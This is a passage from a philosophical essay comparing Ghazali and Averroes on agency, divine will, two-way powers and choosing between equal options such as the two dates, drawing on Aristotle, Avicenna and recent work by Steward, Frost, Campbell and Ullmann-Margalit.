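The case is harder if one man lights the fire and another pushes the victim in. If they planned the murder together, both are agents of it on either definition. But if the first man lit the fire only to cook his supper, it would be absurd to call him the killer, even though he acted earlier and nobody would have burned without him. Ghazali can explain this easily, since the man willed only to cook. Averroes cannot use "first mover" to mean the earliest person to contribute. He has to say that the second man used the fire to kill and the first did not, and that depends on what each man was trying to do. Ghazali is therefore right that will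 helps to settle who the killer is, even on Averroes's account, but this does not show that the fire didn't burn the victim.

### Killers and agents

These examples suggest that "killer" may be the wrong word for testing what an agent is. The English translations happen to illustrate the problem, since Simon van den Bergh's version of Averroes has "killer" where Sabih Ahmad Kamali's version of Ghazali has "murderer". A fire could not be a murderer even if it were an agent, because murder is a wrong for which someone is to blame. When people insist that the man killed the victim and the fire did not, they may only be saying who is to blame for the death.

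We can test Ghazali's explanation with a harmless example. A woman lights a stove to warm a room. As with the man thrown into the fire, the effect has a voluntary cause, the woman, and a nearer, involuntary one, the stove. People say both that she warmed the room and that the stove warmed it, and nobody feels a need to correct the second statement. If Ghazali's explanation were right, they should be as reluctant to say that the stove warmed the room as they were to say that the fire killed the man.

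Ghazali could answer that people blame the man for the death because they think he brought it about, so responsibility cannot easily be separated from agency. That is plausible, but it shows only that someone who is to blame must be an agent. Ghazali needs the converse, that every agent is the sort of thing that could be to blame, and the example does not support that.

Ghazali's own theology makes the objection harder to answer. He holds that when a man moves his finger in water, God, not the man, moves the water. The victim's burning seems related to the throw in the same way that the water's movement is related to the finger's, so it should also be God's act. But Ghazali says the man who threw the victim is the killer. If both claims are true, "killer" must mean something other than the agent of the burning.

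The Muʿtazilites had already drawn a similar distinction in their example of the blow and the coma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they thought that God brings the coma into being, unless something impedes it, but they called the man who struck the blow its source in order to hold him alone responsible for it.

Ghazali might reply that the killing is the throw itself, which people call a killing because of what God creates afterwards. Davidson similarly counted pulling the lever and opening the trap as one action. Ghazali's reply would let the man be the killer without being the agent of the burning. But then the man and the fire are no longer rival candidates for the agent of the same act, and Ghazali's argument depends on comparing them in that way.

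### God as the first mover

The principle that an act belongs only to its first mover is also awkward for Averroes, who thinks that every series of movers leads back to God. The principle then seems to make God the killer and the man who threw the victim his instrument. That would bring Averroes close to the Ashʿarites, whom he criticises for denying that created things act. He even compares the world to a state in which many deputies get their authority from one ruler alone.

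He could answer by distinguishing an instrument from a cause that has its own nature. An arrow wounds only with the motion the archer gives it, whereas a fire heats things by its own nature, whether or not anybody is using it. Similarly, a deputy who settles a quarrel has settled it himself, although he needed the ruler's authority to do so.

Averroes argues along these lines later in his third discussion. The theologians' most convincing argument, he says, is that if caused things could act, there would be an infinite regress of agents. He replies that a thing acts because it actually exists, not because something else caused it. A series of caused agents can therefore end in an agent that has no cause, and the others will still have acted. He also thinks the Ashʿarites have undermined their own belief in living things, because they deny that the creatures around us act, and we infer that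 something is alive from its acts.

This answer creates a problem for his reply to Ghazali. If a thing with its own nature is not a mere instrument, then neither was the fire. Averroes can say that the fire heats flesh by its nature and the man uses that heat to kill, so the burning is the fire's act and the killing is the man's. But he must then limit his principle about first movers, because the burning is the fire's act even though the man came before the fire. An opponent could also ask why God does not use the man's will as the man uses the fire's heat. Averroes says that human beings move towards their end voluntarily while other things do so by nature, and that this is why only human beings have duties. That distinguishes the man from the fire, but it does not show that the man's will is independent of God's.

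López Farjeat presses this point, arguing that secondary causes (causes other than God) could also depend on God's will, and that God may determine which option a person takes even when that person seems to be choosing between opposites. He concludes that Averroes does not refute the Ashʿarites' determinism. This seems right, but their denial that created things have effects goes further than determinism. Even if God determined that the man would throw his victim into the fire, the man could still have thrown him and the fire could still have burned him.

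Averroes still has to show that the fire did burn the man. He says that the theologians contradict the senses, because people perceive things acting on other things. Elsewhere in his reply, which López Farjeat quotes, he argues that people can infer an unseen agent only from causes they can see. He concludes that the Muslim belief that there is no creator but God cannot mean that visible things cause nothing. Ghazali would accept that people see cotton burn when fire touches it, but he denies that they see the fire making it burn.

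## Acting by nature, by will and by necessity

When a man throws someone into a fire, the man acts by will and the fire by nature. Both are agents on Averroes's definition, so he needs another way to tell them apart. He says that a natural agent does only one thing, as warmth heats and cold cools, while a voluntary agent does an act at one time and its opposite at another, from knowledge and deliberation. He puts God in neither class. Ghazali had argued that a cause has no will if it cannot hold back its effect. If Ghazali is right, it is hard to see how Averroes's God could be anything but a natural agent.

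### Heat and medicine

The distinction comes from the ninth book of Aristotle's *Metaphysics*, which separates powers that involve reason from powers that do not. A hot thing can only heat, but medical knowledge is "of health and disease", as Campbell (2026) translates the passage in *Rational Powers and Knowledge of Counterparts in Aristotle*. A doctor has to know what health is, and because disease is the lack of health, he also knows what disease is. He could therefore use his knowledge to make a patient ill. Plato had made a similar point about arithmetic in his *Hippias Minor*. According to the *Introduction* (2026) to a special issue of the journal *Philosophy*, Socrates argues there that only an expert in a subject can lie about it.

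According to Aristotle, when fire meets something it can burn and nothing gets in the way, it has to burn it. If medical knowledge worked like this, a doctor who met a patient would make him healthy and ill at the same time. Since that is impossible, Aristotle says that desire or choice must determine which of the two the doctor does.

The phrase "one thing only" needs some care, because a natural cause can have opposite effects. The philosophers in Ghazali's book remark that the sun whitens washed clothes and darkens people's faces, and that it melts some substances and hardens others. Nobody thinks that the sun chooses between these effects. They differ because the things it shines on differ. Averroes therefore needs the rest of his definition, knowledge and deliberation. A doctor, by contrast, can heal or harm the same patient in the same condition, depending on what he wants.

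This still leaves open whether the doctor could have done otherwise on a particular occasion. Suppose he heals a friend on Monday and poisons an enemy on Tuesday. He has done opposite things at different times, as Averroes requires, but perhaps his affection made the first act inevitable and his hatred the second. Aristotle himself says that a person who decisively desires one of two things will do it, if the circumstances are right. So someone could be a voluntary agent in Averroes's sense even if each of his acts was necessary when he did it, whereas Ghazali also requires the ability to hold back.

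### Will and choice

Ghazali's definition of an agent mentions both will (*irāda*) and choice (*ikhtiyār*), which al-Farabi had distinguished. In *The Political Regime*, al-Farabi treats will as a desire that follows from awareness of something. An animal that sees or imagines food can have a will. Choice is a desire that comes from reasoning, and only human beings have it. Al-Farabi connects choice with praise, blame, reward and punishment, because it allows people to pursue happiness or turn away from it. By this standard, a leopard that leaves its cage and attacks someone has a will but makes no choice.

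Neither of Farabi's terms fits the philosophers' God very well, because their God has no senses or imagination and does not work out what to do step by step. Avicenna avoided this problem by defining willed acts by elimination. In the *Book of Knowledge*, he says that every act happens by nature, by will or by accident. An act that comes from the agent's knowledge happens neither by nature nor by accident, so it must happen by will. God knows what comes from him and that it comes from him, so he wills it. In *The Healing*, Avicenna adds that God is content with what comes from him, so nothing about it is against his wishes.

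The argument depends on the difference between acting *from* knowledge and acting *with* knowledge. A man who slips off a roof knows that he is falling, and may even be content to fall if he sees a haystack below. But he does not fall by will, because he would have fallen even without knowing it. Avicenna's account requires God's knowledge to produce the world, not merely to accompany its production.

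In Ghazali's eleventh problem, which Averroes quotes, the philosophers say that the world would not exist without God's knowledge of it, whereas the sun's light does not depend on what the sun knows. Ghazali answers that other philosophers say the world follows from God's essence alone. He assumes that Avicenna joins them in denying God's will, and asks why Avicenna should not agree with them on this point too. Avicenna would reject the assumption, since he says that God does will, but he still needs to show that God's knowledge makes a difference.

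Ghazali also asks how much God would have to know. A man who pushes a stone off a mountain must know that he is pushing it, but he need not know everything it will hit on the way down. In Avicenna's account, God directly produces only the first intellect. Even if this act requires knowledge, Ghazali says, God could be ignorant of everything that follows from it, and so of almost the whole world. Averroes answers that an agent with perfect knowledge also knows the consequences of what he does. This is a reasonable claim about God, but it relies on God's perfection, not on anything about voluntary action.

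### Whether a necessary act can be willed

Ghazali's main objection is that the philosophers' God cannot refrain from acting. He says that the sun cannot hold back its light and fire cannot hold back its heat. Ghazali thinks that if God is equally unable to hold back what comes from him, then God acts by nature, regardless of what he knows.

Avicenna answers this in *The Healing*. He notes that people often attribute power only to things that sometimes act and sometimes do not. He thinks an agent has power if he acts when he wills and would not act if he did not will. A conditional statement can be true even if its condition is never met. "If God did not will the world, it would not exist" may therefore be true although God always wills it. The sun is different because its light does not depend on any will. Answers like this lead Legenhausen to call Avicenna a compatibilist.

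Ghazali could ask whether God was able to will anything else. Avicenna has to say no, since he thinks God's will is as unchanging as God. Ghazali would then regard the conditional as useless, because it describes what would follow if God willed something else, which could never happen.

But some examples from human conduct support Avicenna. Aristotle thought that a just person's firm character makes it impossible for him to act unjustly. According to the *Introduction*, this is why Aristotle rejected Plato's comparison between virtues and crafts, which people can use well or badly. Suppose a neighbour leaves money with an honest woman, who returns it when he asks. She knows what she is doing and approves of it, and she could not have brought herself to steal the money. Yet she seems to have returned it willingly, and no less voluntarily than a less honest woman would have after hesitating.

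Ghazali might reply that the honest woman did have the power to keep the money, since nothing would have stopped her if she had wanted to. But Avicenna uses the same conditional about God. Ghazali would do better to point out that she may have become honest through earlier choices, when she could still have acted dishonestly, whereas Avicenna's God never had an alternative. The example therefore shows that a person can will an act she could not have avoided at the time, but not that an agent could will something if no alternative had ever been open to it.

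Ruffus and McGinnis (2015), in *Willful Understanding*, argue that Avicenna can account for divine freedom, and that readers can settle the question only by analysing his theory of action. They also argue that humans can act freely in his system, "at least in the case of prophets and sages". This restriction makes more sense if an agent's freedom depends on how well it understands what it does than if freedom consists only in having open alternatives, since sages presumably have no more alternatives than anyone else. Avicenna's God would then be the freest agent of all, but Ghazali would object that this is not the kind of freedom he was asking about.

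### A God in neither class

Avicenna classes God's act as willed. Averroes prefers to say that it is neither natural nor voluntary in the ordinary sense of those words. He argues that people will what they lack and choose the better of two things for themselves, whereas God lacks nothing and needs nothing better. People's will also ceases when they get what they want, and God cannot undergo such a change. Averroes adds that willing is a desire that moves a body. He accuses the theologians of ignoring all this and turning God into "an eternal man".

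Averroes also denies that God is a natural agent, because natural agents act without knowledge. He supports this with a version of Aristotle's argument about the doctor. God knows opposites, so if his knowledge were enough to produce what he knows, opposites would come from him together, which is absurd. Only one does, so God must have another attribute besides knowledge, which Averroes says is what the philosophers mean by God's will.

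Here "will" refers to whatever in God makes one of two known possibilities actual. Fire has no such thing, and neither would a sun that merely knew about its own light. The word therefore has a definite meaning, and so far Ghazali's complaint that the philosophers use empty words seems unfair.

Averroes does not keep to this account. Elsewhere in the same discussion, he says that God's will is "nothing but" the fact that every act comes from God through knowledge, which does not sound like another attribute. In his first discussion, he says that proof might lead to "a power which is neither voluntary nor natural", known in the religious law as "will". This is much closer to Ghazali's charge that the philosophers had a cause of their own and borrowed a religious name for it.

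In that same passage, Averroes criticises the Ashʿarites for believing in a God who eternally wills one of two opposites. He says that a will is a capacity to choose either opposite, so they have made something possible into something necessary and abandoned the definition of will. But Averroes also thinks that God's act is necessary and has no beginning, so the criticism applies to him as well. He says elsewhere that God does the better of two opposites "although both are possible". Perhaps he means that each is possible considered by itself, and that God's goodness rules out the worse one. This would be consistent, but Ghazali wanted to know whether God could have done otherwise, and on this reading God could not.

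Averroes's parallel with knowledge helps him explain how God's attributes differ from ours, at least in the direction of causation. Human knowledge is an effect of the things people know. A woman knows that a tree is tall, for example, because it is tall and she has looked at it. God's knowledge, by contrast, produces the things he knows. Human will is similarly an effect of the thing a person wants, while God's will cannot be an effect of anything. A carpenter who knows what a chair will be like before it exists offers a rough human model of knowledge that produces its object.

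The parallel also weakens Averroes's reply to Ghazali. Averroes says that God both knows and does not know things, because God does not know them in the human way. By the same reasoning, God both wills and does not will. Ghazali's claim that the philosophers' God has no will would then be true in one sense, and Averroes could object only that Ghazali had left out the other.

Ghazali is not in a much better position than Averroes and can hardly criticize him on this point, because both believe in a will unlike any we know. Ghazali's God wills eternally that the world should begin at a certain moment, without any change in himself. The philosophers object that human beings cannot do this, since a man who decides today to get up tomorrow still needs a new impulse in the morning to get out of bed. Ghazali answers that the eternal will does not resemble the human will.

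Ghazali and Averroes disagree about which features of human will are essential to will. For Ghazali, a will requires the ability to abstain but not a new impulse. For Averroes, it requires knowledge and the selection of the better alternative, but not change or unsatisfied desire. But if God's goodness makes that selection inevitable, "goodness" seems a sufficient name for the extra attribute. Averroes comes close to conceding this when he lists knowledge, excellence and power, but not will, as the three attributes that the philosophers consider most appropriate to God.

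Latin philosophers later had a comparable disagreement about human beings. The *Introduction* describes a reading of Thomas Aquinas on which the will accepts whatever the intellect judges to be best. John Duns Scotus, a Franciscan who wrote around 1300, held that the will can refuse. Suppose the apostle Peter concludes out of fear that it would be best to deny Christ. On this reading of Aquinas, he has to choose to do so, while Scotus thinks he can still choose not to. Averroes's God also has to choose what he judges best, but his judgement is never wrong. Ghazali thought that a will that could only agree with the intellect would add nothing to it.

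### What a beginning would prove

Ghazali says in his second preface that the fundamental question between him and the philosophers is whether the world is eternal or began in time. The question matters to him partly because he uses the world's beginning as evidence of God's will, and in the twelfth problem he claims that nothing else proves it. He does not spell out the inference there, but it is easy to supply. A natural cause acts as soon as it has everything it needs. If the cause of the world has always existed and needs nothing else, and yet the world began, then the cause must have been able to refrain from acting.

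Averroes finds this claim astonishing. He says that things begin to exist by nature, by will or by chance. If will were the only source of new things, it would be part of the definition of beginning to exist, but it is not. He adds that a world with a beginning would more plausibly have come from natural principles than from those that produce works of art.

That is a good reply to the claim that every beginning requires a will, but Ghazali's argument requires one only for the beginning of the whole world. Fire starts burning cotton at noon because someone brought the cotton at noon, but before the world existed there was nothing to bring. If an unchanging cause produced something new when all its conditions were already met, it did not act like fire, which starts burning when a missing condition is met. Averroes's stronger reply is that there was no first moment, so there is no beginning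 to explain.

The inference gives Ghazali a reason to care about the beginning of the world, but it does not show that every act must have a beginning. He and the philosophers discussed that question using the example of a finger that has always been moving in water. The example requires the finger and the water to move at the same time. The philosophers argue that if the water moved later than the finger, both would briefly occupy the same place, and if it moved earlier, there would be a gap between them.

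Averroes accepts the comparison for movement, but not for things that remain as they are, such as a house. In Ghazali's book, the philosophers accuse the theologians of thinking that the world could go on existing without God, as a building remains when the builder has gone. The philosophers say that a house stands because its materials hold together, not because of its builder, and that a house made of water would not stand. Averroes agrees that a finished house does not need its builder, and says that the world would not need God either if it were like a house.

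But Averroes thinks that some things exist only by moving. Wind is one of his examples, since it no longer exists once it stops moving. He thinks the heavens are like this too, so whatever keeps them moving also keeps them in existence. Because their coming to be is never finished, he considers everlasting production to be production in the fullest sense.

Averroes's defence differs from Avicenna's argument that an agent gives a thing only its existence, which Averroes calls sophistical. He argues that an agent works on what exists potentially but is not yet actual, because something fully actual needs no agent and an agent cannot work on sheer nothing. He can therefore agree with Ghazali that every act involves some non-existence. But Ghazali places that non-existence before the world, while Averroes places it in every stage of the world's movement, since each stage was only potential until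 it happened.

Averroes's argument depends heavily on comparing the heavens to wind, which exists only while it moves. A potter's wheel still exists when it stops turning, so if the heavens were like a wheel, God would be the agent only of their turning. Averroes says in one place that the heavenly bodies "subsist through their movement", but soon afterwards he says that their existence reaches its perfection through movement. The second statement is weaker, and would also be true of a potter's wheel, which fulfils its purpose only when it turns. He needs the first, which rests on a theory of the heavens that no one now accepts.

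The comparison with a builder does not describe the Ashʿarites very well. They held that God makes the world again at every moment, so their world would disappear without him, just as Averroes's would. The remaining dispute is whether God's production of the world had a beginning. Averroes complains that the theologians divide God's eternity into an endless past in which he does nothing and an endless future in which he acts. Ghazali could answer that a voluntary agent can wait, but he would then have to explain what made God stop waiting, when every earlier moment was just as suitable.

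### Two-way powers

Philosophers today call the ability to act or hold back a "two-way power", a single power to do something or its opposite. A plant's circumstances determine that it will grow, but a person seems able either to raise her arm or to leave it where it is. In *Agency and Two-way Powers*, Alvarez (2013) uses this idea to characterise human agency, saying that a person who has the power to do something also has the power not to do it. This is consistent with her earlier view, developed with Hyman, that acid is an agent of a different kind, one that has no such choice.

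Helen Steward thinks animals also have two-way powers, and that such powers are incompatible with determinism, the view that earlier events fix everything that happens. Alvarez has explored how the two could be compatible.

Steward has also defended the two-way power against an example by the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt. A man, Jones, decides to do something for his own reasons. Unknown to him, someone else is ready to make him do it if he shows any sign of deciding otherwise, but never has to intervene. Frankfurt concluded that Jones is responsible for what he did although he could not have done anything else. In *Frankfurt cases, alternative possibilities and agency as a two-way power*, Steward (2022) replies that Jones exercises a two-way power when he acts, which already implies that he could have done otherwise. In her view, being the source of an action includes having some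 leeway.

If Steward is right, Ghazali's demand is part of what it means to act. Even if she is wrong, Frankfurt's example would not fully vindicate Avicenna. The man in the background removes Jones's alternatives but plays no part in what Jones does, whereas the necessity in Avicenna's God both removes the alternatives and produces the act. Avicenna might say that the act is more God's own because the necessity comes from God himself and not from a bystander. But fire also heats because of its own nature, so he would still have to rely on God's knowledge to distinguish God's act from fire's.

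Kim Frost raised a difficulty for the idea of a two-way power. As Steward (2020) explains it in *Agency as a Two-Way Power*, we identify powers by what they are powers to do. If a single description covers both exercises of a two-way power, the power is really one-way, just as being able to cry on any day of the week is not a seven-way power. If no single description covers both, there seem to be two separate powers, one for acting and one for refraining. Steward and Frost have each proposed a solution.

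Frost solves this by returning to Aristotle. Healing and harming belong together because both use the same knowledge of what health is. This suits Averroes, whose voluntary agent does opposite things from knowledge. It is less useful to Ghazali, because knowing how to move a finger does not obviously include knowing how to keep it still. He could say that moving the finger and keeping it still can both be described as "settling whether the finger moves". Frost could then call this a one-way power to settle things. But fire would not have this power, and that might be all Ghazali needs, if he can explain settling without mentioning a power to do either of two things.

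Being able to do either of two opposites also differs from being able to refrain from acting. A doctor can heal or harm a patient, but can also do neither. A God who makes the better of two possible worlds might be able to make either one and still be unable to refrain from making any world. So when Averroes says that God does the better of two opposites, he leaves unanswered the part of Ghazali's question about whether God could have made no world.

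Recent work on Aristotle makes him harder for anyone in this debate to cite in support. In the 2026 special issue, Frost argues that Aristotle's two-way powers consist in systematic knowledge, and that Aristotle treats voluntary action as a separate topic. He concludes that these powers have "nothing much to do with freedom". He still thinks Aristotle gives the best account of them, because it makes neither of the contrary results an accident.

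Campbell goes further and denies that Aristotle believed in a single power with two opposite effects. On his reading, a doctor exercises medical knowledge by thinking about health or disease, and this leads to the patient's recovery or illness only in combination with desire and other powers.

Campbell also disputes how Alvarez and Steward read Aristotle. Alvarez cites a sentence in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that W. D. Ross translates as saying that whenever acting is "in our power", so is not acting. Campbell points out that the Greek phrase means "up to us" and is unrelated to Aristotle's word for a power. He thinks Aristotle means only that we, rather than nature, necessity or chance, cause what we do and fail to do. Steward relies on Ross's translation of another sentence, in which "the animal" does whatever it decisively desires, but the Greek has no expressed subject, and the surrounding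 lines concern beings that can reason.

These corrections seem persuasive as readings of Aristotle, and they fit Averroes's argument about God well. Averroes also thinks that knowledge of opposites produces nothing until something else selects one of them. But if Campbell and Frost are right, Aristotle was explaining how one kind of expertise can have opposite results, not asking whether the expert could have refrained. Averroes can therefore adopt all of Aristotle's distinction between heat and medicine without answering Ghazali.

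Someone who sides with Ghazali has to explain how an agent can settle an outcome that was open. The *Introduction* summarises two recent attempts. Thomas Pink holds that an agent determines the result of her action but might not have determined it. He argues that this cannot be ordinary causation, because a cause either necessitates its effect or leaves it undetermined. Vanessa Carr replies that no form of determination can be contingent in this way. She proposes that an action determines its result without causing it, because the result is not separate from the action. An arm's rising, for instance, might be part of the act of raising it. This does not imply determinism, because no earlier event determined the result.

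Carr's proposal explains how the agent settles whether her arm goes up. Avicenna would ask why she raised it at all. He thought only a cause that guarantees an event can explain it, and on Carr's view nothing before the action guarantees it. Ghazali would have to reject Avicenna's principle and say that a will can explain an act it did not have to produce.

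## Choosing between two equal things

According to Ghazali, God willed from eternity that the world should begin at one moment, although any other moment would apparently have done as well. The philosophers in Ghazali's first problem think this is impossible, because nothing could have made God's will settle on that moment. They raise the same objection about qualities, asking why God's will made a surface white when it could have been black. Ghazali answers by explaining what a will does that power cannot.

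### Why power is not enough

A God who has the power to make something white has just as much power to make it black. His power therefore cannot explain which colour the thing has, and something else must. Ghazali says this is the will, an attribute whose function is "to distinguish something from its like". If the will did not do this, he says, power would be enough by itself.

Aristotle and Averroes could accept the first part of this argument, since they say much the same about a doctor's knowledge. But healing and harming are very different, and the doctor can prefer one. Ghazali needs a will that can also choose between options when neither is better.

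The philosophers ask why God's will settles on one option and not the other. Ghazali replies that this is like asking why knowledge encompasses what is known, since that is what knowledge does. This explains why a will selects something, but not why it selects one option rather than the other. Similarly, a definition of knowledge doesn't explain why a woman knows about one tree and not the tree behind it, though the explanation might be that she could see only the first. Ghazali has to say that God's choice has no further explanation.

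The philosophers reply that if nobody may ask why an eternal will selected what it did, then nobody may ask for the cause of an eternal world either, and there is no need to look for a creator. They also say that a selection without a reason is a matter of chance, in which case the world might have got its shape by chance too.

### The glasses and the dates

The philosophers think that an attribute that distinguishes like from like is a contradiction, because things are alike only if nothing distinguishes them. Two black things are alike in colour but differ in place or time. If they had the same place and time as well, they would be one thing. So any two options differ in some way.

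The philosophers also appeal to the human will, from which they think people get the idea of a divine will. Suppose a thirsty man has two glasses of water that would serve him equally well. They say he can take one only if he thinks it is prettier or lighter, if it is nearer his right hand and he is right-handed, or if there is some other cause, which may be hidden.

Ghazali first replies that God's will may be able to do what ours cannot. He says that if the philosophers object to calling this attribute a will, they can give it another name, since the dispute is not about names. This is surprising, because in the third problem he refuses to let them use "agent" without its proper meaning. Averroes points out that this reply gives "will" a different meaning for God than for people. Ghazali would then need to show that God has a will in the sense required by his own definition of an agent.

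His second reply is that even a human being can distinguish like from like. He imagines a man who badly wants two dates but can take only one. Neither date is prettier, nearer or easier to reach. Ghazali thinks the philosophers must either deny that the dates could be equal, which he calls silly because we can suppose that they are, or accept that they are equal and say that the man will stand gazing at them for ever, which he considers absurd. European philosophers later discussed Buridan's ass, a donkey that starves between two identical piles of hay. It is named after the fourteenth-century philosopher Jean Buridan.

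The philosophers can also explain why people do not starve in front of two dates. Perhaps the man takes one because he looked at it first, or because his arm was already leaning towards it. Ghazali asks us to imagine that no such causes exist, and says the man would still take a date. This is plausible but hard to test, because nobody can observe a man without any hidden causes. The philosophers' claim is equally hard to test, since they can suppose a hidden cause whenever someone takes a date.

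### What the hungry man prefers

Averroes rejects both options Ghazali offers. He agrees that the dates are equal and that the man takes one, but denies that the man's will distinguishes between them. The man prefers taking a date to taking none, but has no preference between the two, since either would satisfy him. If his will settled on one date because of a feature that only that date had, the dates would not be alike in the relevant way.

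This explains well why the man does not stand there for ever. Going hungry is worse than eating either date, so he has a reason to take one, even though he has no reason to take the left one rather than the right. The story seems puzzling only if we compare the dates with each other and forget that he can also leave them both.

Still, Averroes does not explain why the man's hand goes to one date rather than the other. He could attribute this to nature or chance. The man's will would be responsible for his eating a date, and his habits or the position of his arm would determine which one.

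But sometimes a person has to settle on one of two equal things before her body does anything about it. Suppose a traveller has heard of two equally good inns and has to write to a friend today saying where she will stay next week. Writing that she will stay at one inn or the other would be useless. She decides on the Swan and asks her friend to meet her there. She doesn't prefer the Swan, but she now intends to go there in particular, and she makes other plans on that basis.

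Averroes says that to distinguish one thing from another is to give it a preference. The traveller did not do that, yet her will did settle on one of two equal options. Ghazali is right about this much. The example does not show that nothing else caused her to settle on the Swan, because its name may simply have come to mind first. (Ghazali says elsewhere that human choice follows the option a person judges better, so he may have used the dates only as an argument against the philosophers.)

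Averroes's reply also does not work for God, who has no hands or habits. If God had willed only that a world exist at some moment or other, nothing else would have existed to determine which moment. Averroes therefore has to deny that God ever faces equal options. He says the philosophers granted equal options only for the sake of argument. In his view, God's options are opposites such as existence and non-existence, and existence is better.

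That gives God a reason to make a world, but not to make it at a particular moment. Averroes argues separately that there was either no time before the world began or an infinite time, and that in neither case is there a definite moment to which God's will could attach itself. Ghazali thinks that God created time, so he should accept that there was no time before the world. He can then say that God did not pass over any earlier moments, because there weren't any. But he also loses his main example of God selecting one of several equal things.

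### The poles of the heavens

Ghazali takes other examples from the philosophers' own astronomy. They thought that the heavens were nested spheres turning around the Earth. When a sphere turns, two opposite points on it, the poles, stay still. The philosophers held that the parts of a heavenly sphere are all alike, which seems especially clear in the outermost sphere, since it has no stars. That sphere has infinitely many pairs of opposite points, and Ghazali asks why one pair became the poles rather than another.

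Ghazali expects the philosophers to say that the size of the world and the number of the spheres are the best possible, even if people cannot see why. He notes that he could say the same about time, since some people have held that God created the world at the fittest moment. But he uses the poles as his example because he thinks no point on a uniform sphere could be fitter than another.

The philosophers might answer that the polar points have a special property that suits them to stay still. Ghazali says they would then have to give up their proof that the heavens must be round, which relies on the heavens' matter being uniform and on a shape with corners having parts that differ. He also asks whether other points could have had the property. If so, the philosophers still need to explain why only two points have it, and if not, why the other points could not, since all are parts of the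 same body.

Ghazali makes a similar argument about the direction in which the celestial spheres turn. The philosophers said the outermost sphere turns from east to west, and the ones below it from west to east. They thought these opposite movements produce the changing arrangements of the stars, which cause events on Earth. Ghazali grants that the spheres have to turn in opposite directions. But he says that if every sphere turned the other way, the arrangements would vary just as much.

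Averroes replies that the nature of the spheres determines both their poles and their directions. He thinks the spheres are living beings and compares their poles to an animal's organs of locomotion, which must be in particular places on its body. Nobody supposes that a crab might as well move in the same direction as a man, because their shapes visibly differ. The points on a sphere differ in their powers, he says, but people assume that any point could be a pole because the spheres all have the same shape. In his view, the theologians are like people who look at a manufactured object without knowing its purpose and imagine that it could have had any shape.

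Averroes is right that failing to see a difference does not prove that there is none. But an animal needs its legs where they can reach the ground, and he mentions no comparable advantage in having the poles where they are. He says that the best body must move in the best direction, without saying what makes that direction better than its opposite. He might also argue that parts with different powers can still form a perfect sphere, but then the philosophers cannot infer that the heavens are round from the simplicity of their nature alone.

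Averroes admits that his explanation is tentative and tells his readers to look for the proof elsewhere. Ghazali only needed to show that the philosophers had no such proof, so his argument from the poles is fairly successful. Nobody now believes in the spheres, but one can raise the same difficulty wherever several arrangements would serve a purpose equally well, as when a baker has to choose where to start cutting a plain round cake.

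### Picking and choosing

In "Picking and Choosing" (1977), the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguish choosing from picking. By their definition, which Sunstein quotes in *Picking vs. Choosing*, people choose when differences in their preferences determine what they take, and pick when they are indifferent between the options. Sunstein thinks that people pick often, in grocery shops and even in the voting booth.

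In *Opting*, Ullmann-Margalit describes someone with a bowl of apparently identical candies in front of him, who may take only one and prefers taking one to taking none. This is very close to Averroes's example of the man with the dates. She quotes Leibniz as saying that there can be no choice between absolutely indifferent things, because a choice must have a reason. She reaches a similar conclusion about choosing, but says that people can still pick.

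Ullmann-Margalit also notes that picking need not be trivial, since it depends on the reasons being equally balanced. A rescuer who can reach only one of two drowning strangers may have to pick, and waiting for a reason to prefer one of them would be a terrible mistake.

In these terms, the hungry man chooses to take a date and picks the left one. This states Averroes's view more clearly but does not explain what happens when someone picks. Stone (2011) says in *The Concept of Picking* that an agent whose reasons do not single out an option must rely on "a causal process unrelated to reasons". Stone adds that all human behaviour has causes, but those causes are not always reasons.

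Ghazali's philosophers do not distinguish between reasons and causes. If the thirsty man takes a glass because he thinks it is prettier, he has a reason for taking it, but if he takes it because he is right-handed, his right-handedness may be only a cause. He need not think that the glass on the right is better. The philosophers can therefore be right that something always explains which glass a person takes, but wrong if they think he must see some advantage in it. If Stone is right, human beings do not need a special attribute for distinguishing like from like, because ordinary causes can determine which of two like things they take.

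### Coins and random machines

People sometimes toss a coin when they have no reason to prefer either option. Stone (2014), in *Non-Reasoned Decision-Making*, distinguishes this kind of randomizing from picking. Suppose the man with the dates decides to take the left one if the coin lands heads. Once it lands heads, he has a reason to take the left date. But he had no reason to let heads mean left rather than right. He could toss a second coin to decide this, but he would have to assign meanings to its sides too. So at some point he has to pick without a coin.

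A machine can avoid this problem if someone has already assigned the outcomes. Suppose a machine contains two identical sweets and a spinning wheel. When a child presses a button, the wheel stops, and its position determines which sweet the machine releases. The machine never gets stuck between the sweets, even though it has no preferences.

If the speed of the wheel and the timing of the button determine which sweet comes out, the machine does not strictly distinguish like from like. The result depends on something other than the sweets, just as the result of a coin toss depends on how hard someone tosses the coin. The philosophers could call the speed and timing a hidden cause.

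But on the usual interpretation of quantum physics, nothing determines exactly when a radioactive atom will decay. A machine that used radioactive decay instead of the wheel might release the left sweet one time and the right the next, even though everything beforehand was the same. It would then do what Ghazali says a will is for. He still would not conclude that the machine has a will, because it does not know anything.

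Ghazali could say that each atom decays when God wills it to. This fits his view that God alone causes events, but it assumes that only a will could break the tie. His argument about power shows at most that something besides power must break it. He needs a further argument to show that this is a will rather than a random process.

Ghazali can distinguish God from the machine by saying that God knows what he selects. But God knows both options equally well, so his knowledge cannot explain why he selects one over the other. In Avicenna's terms, Ghazali's God may make the world from knowledge, but when he selects one of two equal places for its poles, his knowledge seems only to accompany the selection.

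## How voluntary movement is told from involuntary movement

A hand trembling from illness and a hand waving may move in much the same way, but Ghazali and Averroes both thought that only the wave is voluntary. A person can judge whether his own movement is voluntary by what he notices as he moves, while other people can judge only by what they see him do. Muslim theologians used both kinds of evidence and disagreed about how much they prove.

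### The trembling hand

Al-Ashʿari contrasted a man who shakes from palsy or fever with a man who walks back and forth. He said everyone knows, without needing an argument, that the two movements differ. If the sick man is powerless over his shaking, the other man must have power over his walking.

Ghazali repeats the contrast in *Moderation in Belief*, the statement of his own theology that he wrote soon after the *Incoherence*. He directs it against theologians who thought human beings have no power over their actions. They would have to say that waving a hand is no different from a tremor, and each of them could refute this by moving his hand.

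This is a good argument against people who deny any difference, but it does not show what the difference is. A man who waves usually wants to wave, expects his hand to move, and could stop, and any of these could be the difference. Ghazali says that the difference is power. The English translations of the *Incoherence* differ on how he reaches that conclusion. Van den Bergh, translating the passage as Averroes quoted it, has people "find" that the differentiating factor is power. Kamali, translating Ghazali, has them observe a distinction and "designate" its cause as power. On Kamali's reading Ghazali claims less, because a person can notice that two movements differ and name whatever explains the difference without noticing the explanation itself.

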